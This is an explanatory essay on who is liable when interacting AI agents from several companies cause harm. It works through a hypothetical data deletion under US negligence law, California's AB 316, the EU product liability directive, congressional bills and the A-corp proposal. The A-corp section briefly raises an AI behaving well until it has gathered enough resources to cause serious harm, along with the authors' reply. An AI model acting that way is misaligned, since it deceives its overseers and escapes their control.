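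| Model vendor | Its model misread the request | It can't test every use of a general model | The model's version and the text it received |
| Research firm | Its agent could delete strangers' files | The agent ran a preview first | The agent's permissions and the command it sent |
| Tool provider | It released a preview that deletes files | It had tested the preview thoroughly | The tool's version, test results and bug reports |

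Careful companies also release software with bugs, so a bug alone doesn't prove that the tool provider was careless. To prove carelessness, Ruth would need to know what the provider had tested and whether anyone had reported the bug before. The provider holds those records, and she can normally demand them only after suing.

Whether a mistake caused the harm is a separate problem. A mistake generally counts as a cause if the harm wouldn't have happened without it, and more than one mistake may meet that test here. The research agent wouldn't have looked for files to delete if the request had been clearer, and it would probably have noticed the photographs and stopped if the preview had worked. An investigator could check the effect of the preview by rerunning the agent many times with a working preview and counting how often the agent stops, which isn't possible with a human employee. But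 the rerun requires the same model, instructions and inputs, and the vendor may have retired the model before the trial.

Now suppose nobody logged the request or the command to the tool. An expert thinks there is a 40% chance that the tool's bug was responsible, a 35% chance that the research agent ordered a real deletion by mistake, and a 25% chance that the purchasing agent requested the deletion. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so Ruth could lose against every company even though at least one of them caused her loss. A log of the command would show whether the research agent had asked for a preview.

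Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he wasn't responsible. That approach helps only if all the defendants were careless. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court required the doctors and nurses to explain what had happened. Ruth is in a similar position because she couldn't see what the agents were doing. But the hospital staff had all taken on the patient's care, while these companies had never dealt with Ruth.

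Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, wants regulators to require a record of every handover between agents, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. To cover Ruth's case, the rule would also have to include commands to ordinary tools. These records would be much better evidence of what caused the harm than of who was at fault. Even with all of them, a court might decide that every company had been reasonably careful, and then Ruth's negligence claim would fail.

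### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm as the reason for the law.

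Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, as the California Legislature clarified in amendments of September 2025. The furniture maker can't defend itself by saying "the agent did it", but it can argue that no reasonable business would have foreseen a purchasing agent causing the loss of a stranger's photographs. These arguments are similar enough that courts will have to work out how to distinguish them.

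Srinivasan objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact. The wording seems broad enough to cover all of them, except perhaps a tool provider whose product contains no AI. The law also doesn't provide a way to divide the loss among them, which is a more serious gap. Srinivasan suggests several ways to do this, including a presumption that the developer of the agent that coordinated the work bears primary responsibility. In Ruth's case, that would be the developer of the purchasing agent, which wrote an unclear request but never touched her files.

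### Answering for someone else's work

An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Ruth wants the court to treat the agents as employees. But software isn't a legal person, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Someone who takes ordinary care with an instrument usually isn't liable when it fails.

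The furniture maker and the research firm look more like a client and a contractor. Clients generally aren't liable for a contractor's mistakes unless they chose the contractor carelessly or the work was especially dangerous. The purchasing agent chose the research firm in seconds, so a record of what it checked would be important evidence.

The lack of an employment relationship is a bigger obstacle to employer-style liability than the lack of authorisation. Srinivasan argues that such liability fails because nobody authorised the particular combination of agents involved, but an employer can be liable for acts it never authorised, such as a delivery driver's speeding.

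Courts and tribunals have been unwilling to let companies fully disclaim responsibility for their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claims against a supplier of screening software to proceed, because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to the software. In its ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant, the Ninth Circuit treated the assistant as the customer's tool. By analogy, this suggests the furniture maker would be liable, though the ruling concerned an anti-hacking law. None of these cases involved one company's agent hiring another's.

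### When the product is defective

Product liability claims can succeed without proof of carelessness. A preview that deletes files is defective no matter how thoroughly the provider tested it, so Ruth would most naturally sue the tool provider. But US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product and whether lost data counts as damaged property. Many states also bar product claims for purely financial loss.

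A model vendor could face a claim as a component supplier. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app. The judge also let the family pursue Google as a supplier of part of the product. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case won't establish whether either company was liable.

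The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software counts as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to change their own laws. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law-firm blog, advises companies to treat the change as a fundamental shift.

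If Ruth lived in Lyon and the same companies supplied their software in the EU after that date, they would stand as follows:

| Company | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Tool provider | Liable for the defective tool, unless it supplied the tool as free, open-source software outside any commercial activity |
| Research firm | Counts as a manufacturer even if it built the agent only for its own use, so it is liable if the agent was defective |
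| Agent developer | Liable if the purchasing agent was defective and that defect caused the loss |
| Model vendor | Liable if a defect in the model made one of the agents defective |
| Furniture maker | Not liable as a mere user, though national negligence law still applies |

The research firm is also responsible for a defective component if the component was within its control, meaning that the firm authorised or consented to the connection. If it installed the file tool, it clearly did. If the agent found the tool by itself, the firm could cite the directive's preamble, under which a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection possible or failing to forbid it. Srinivasan finds a similar weakness in the US rules on component parts, which assume that someone chose the parts in advance. A court could reasonably answer that the firm authorised the tool by letting the agent choose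 its own tools, or that an agent that picks unsafe tools is itself defective.

The rules on evidence would help Ruth considerably. Once she had made a plausible case, a court could order a defendant to disclose the evidence it held. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that its product was defective. The court would presume the same if the product lacked logging that the law required, but this would probably not help Ruth, because the EU AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems and a purchasing agent is unlikely to be one. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, Ruth would need to show only that a defect, or its link to her loss, was likely.

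These powers apply to companies Ruth is already suing. The directive doesn't set common rules for disclosure by third parties, so she might still have trouble getting the storage service to reveal who had opened her folder. She has three years to bring a claim, starting only once she knows, or should know, whom to sue. A separate ten-year limit runs from the product's release, whether or not she knows.

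The directive also leaves out many losses. It compensates only people, so a small business that lost its whole customer database would get nothing under the directive. It also excludes data used for work, even if the owner used it privately too. Ruth could claim for her photographs, but not for drawings she still used to earn money. If she could restore everything from a free backup, she might have no financial loss to claim.

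If several companies are liable, Ruth can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares from them. This protects her if one of them has disappeared. Member states can choose to set up compensation schemes for victims when nobody liable can pay.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have covered some of the remaining gaps by helping people bring negligence claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems before a lawsuit began and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. Because it built on national negligence law, it could have applied to companies that only used AI, such as the furniture maker. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew it in 2025.

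### Bills before Congress

Several federal proposals would make American developers easier to sue. None had become law by early December 2026.

- **AI LEAD Act.** This 2025 bill would apply product liability to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If a developer is insolvent or beyond a US court's reach, the company using its AI may have to pay in its place, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. It could then try to recover the money from the developer.
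- **Trump America AI Act.** This discussion draft would require developers and the companies using their AI to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).
- **CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, reports Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
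- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It probably grew out of the outline in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act fits Ruth's problem best, because she is a third party and nobody intended the deletion. But the vendor would argue that the draft's rule doesn't cover her case, because the model requested a preview and someone else's tool did the deleting. The AI LEAD Act would be more useful if the tool provider had vanished, since the research firm might then have to pay for the harm. That depends on the tool counting as an AI system, which a simple file manager might not.

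### *How to Count AIs*

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law has to establish which AI acted before it can assign responsibility. In their example, a user lets an AI assistant improve the home wifi. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models, and some of the agents connect to a defence contractor's network using default passwords. When the FBI arrives three months later, several agents no longer exist and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

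They distinguish two senses of identity. "Thin" identity links each AI action to a human or company that can answer for it. This is close to attribution in telephone cases, but it is harder for agents, partly because copying a model is far easier than creating a false company. "Thick" identity separates AIs from one another so that each unit the law recognises has lasting, coherent goals. The right unit might be a model, one running copy, a single conversation or a group of agents.

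Thick identity matters to Arbel and colleagues because they want the law to influence agents directly. Owners can't watch every decision, and an agent that needed constant watching would hardly be useful. If a Walmart employee committed murder, a legal system that could punish only Walmart would deter very little. But penalties must reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If the twins share all their goals and don't mind which of them is punished, the law has to treat them as one.

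Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It would work like this:

1. The owners register the A-corp, disclose their identities, and give an AI manager its master key.
2. The manager issues limited keys to other agents. One key might allow purchases of up to $100.
3. Businesses check an agent's key against a public registry, which can also list what the agent may do.
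4. Any action signed with a valid key legally belongs to the A-corp, which can't claim that a subordinate agent exceeded its orders.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone examining the agents' goals. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds both. Because the A-corp can lose them in a lawsuit, its manager has reason to give broad powers only to agents that share the manager's goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly run out of money and disappear.

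Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, because accident victims never choose which agent they deal with, some agents will present false credentials, and some businesses would rather not check. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act in public to use an A-corp, and require businesses to verify them, perhaps starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

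In Ruth's case, the storage service could have identified the research firm's A-corp at once by demanding a credential. The A-corp couldn't have blamed one of its agents, but it could still have argued that it had been careful, because the proposal doesn't define fault. The tool provider would be outside the system, since a file tool doesn't need to be an agent.

One of the three objections the article answers is that AIs don't fear punishment or want money. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent needs only to behave as if it were pursuing goals, and they built a simulation in which readers can see models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation is reasonable evidence that models adjust to penalties they know about, but much weaker evidence that an agent in the middle of a routine task would consider a lawsuit that might come two years later. Ruth's agent also had no harmful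 goal to give up.

Another worry is that an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to cause serious harm, and an A-corp would help it accumulate them. The reply is that legal authorities could see and confiscate those resources, and that an AI that can profit legally has less reason to go rogue. This works only while courts can enforce their orders against the AI. The last objection is that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that people would keep the power to vote, tax and regulate.

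Other scholars doubt that such entities are wise or necessary. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. Maarten Herbosch thinks the case for legal personhood is weaker as long as agents need frequent human guidance. Arbel and colleagues consider that view already out of date, and agents have become more independent since then.

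A more practical objection is that A-corps could be disposable, like the new companies through which barred robocallers have kept operating. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default, so an owner would normally risk only what the A-corp holds. They reply that courts can already make owners pay if they underfund a company or use it for fraud, and that the law could extend this power. But a court can do that only if it can reach the owner. Arbel and colleagues also promise to deal with criminals who switch identities and with single catastrophic harms, but discuss neither in their replies to objections.

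### Four rules for the companies in the middle

The research firm, the agent developer, the model vendor and the tool provider are all intermediaries between the furniture maker and Ruth. Lawmakers could hold them responsible in several ways:

| Rule | Result for Ruth | Comparison with phone companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after notice | Nothing, unless someone had already warned a company about the problem | Warnings strengthen a case, but a firm may close before it pays |
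| Liability for missing records | Payment from a company that can't show what its system did | A firm that vanishes escapes this too, unless another company must pay for it |
| Protection for answering traces | Faster answers, but no money | RGTN evidently answered traces and kept carrying scam calls |
| Strict liability with insurance | Payment without proof of carelessness, even if the company has closed | The FCC is considering a similar bank guarantee for new phone companies |

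Liability after notice resembles the knowledge standards for carriers. It suits companies that see little of what their customers do, such as a model vendor whose model only requested a preview. If twenty people had already reported the same bug, the tool provider would have little excuse. But the first victim gets nothing under this rule, and an agent can do all its damage within an hour of the first warning. Companies may also avoid looking for problems because finding them would count as notice, so the rule should cover problems they deliberately ignored.

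A duty to keep records works only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. If a log would prove that a company owes $50,000, and the fine for losing the log is $5,000, deleting it saves the company $45,000. A better rule would make a company that lost its log liable for the harm unless it could prove that it hadn't contributed. The EU directive has a similar rule for distributors. If no manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The Industry Traceback Group likewise holds a carrier responsible if the upstream firm it names turns out to be an impostor.

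This rule would be hard on an honest small firm that lost its logs in a crash. It would also have no effect when everyone's records are complete, as they were when Ruth's trace succeeded. But it would improve the evidence in many other cases and give companies a reason to avoid partners who keep no logs.

Protection for companies that answer traces could cover lawsuits over the disclosure, such as one from a customer who objects to sharing logs. Bercu wants this protection for carriers, and it would not affect Ruth's claim. Protection could also cover liability for the harm itself, in which case Ruth would lose her claim against the company in exchange for information.

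Some AI bills go further in protecting developers from liability for harm. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give developers a conditional shield from liability and require them to disclose information about their models, according to VentureBeat (2025). Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of the most advanced models if they publish safety protocols and don't cause "critical harms" intentionally or recklessly. Publishing a protocol is much easier than preventing harm, and Ruth's loss is presumably too small to count as a critical harm.

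Strict liability is the only one of these rules under which Ruth would be compensated even if everyone had been careful and kept good records. It need not be expensive for the research firm. Suppose its agents complete ten million tasks a year, and one task in a million destroys data worth $6,000. The firm would owe about $60,000 a year, or 0.6 cents per task, before the insurer's costs. A carrier that owed the fixed $500 per illegal robocall would fare much worse, because that amount can far exceed the harm. But the research firm's figures are invented, and insurers have little experience from which to estimate the real ones. Premiums for new agents could be high enough to keep small companies out.

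It also matters who has to buy the insurance. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and void contracts that shift the cost to others. Large developers are easy to find and can usually pay. But they may be unable to fix a bug in somebody else's file tool, and voiding those contracts would make it harder to pass the cost to a company that could fix it. For ordinary losses like Ruth's, the research firm seems a better choice. It ran the agent that opened her folder, could have limited the agent's permissions, and could recover the money from the tool provider.

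A legal duty to insure wouldn't stop a dishonest firm from operating without cover, so model vendors and agent platforms would have to check for a valid policy before serving a business whose agents act on other people's systems. The policy would also have to pay victims of deliberate fraud, which insurers commonly exclude, and leave the insurer to seek repayment from the insured business. Otherwise, the rule would cover accidents caused by careful companies but wouldn't protect people from the firms most likely to disappear.

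Even then, someone could run an uninsured agent on an open-weight model, with no vendor to check for insurance. Countries face the same problem with uninsured drivers. In Britain, insurers jointly fund a body that compensates those drivers' victims. A similar fund for agents could pay Ruth even if nobody found the operator, though honest companies would bear the cost through their premiums.
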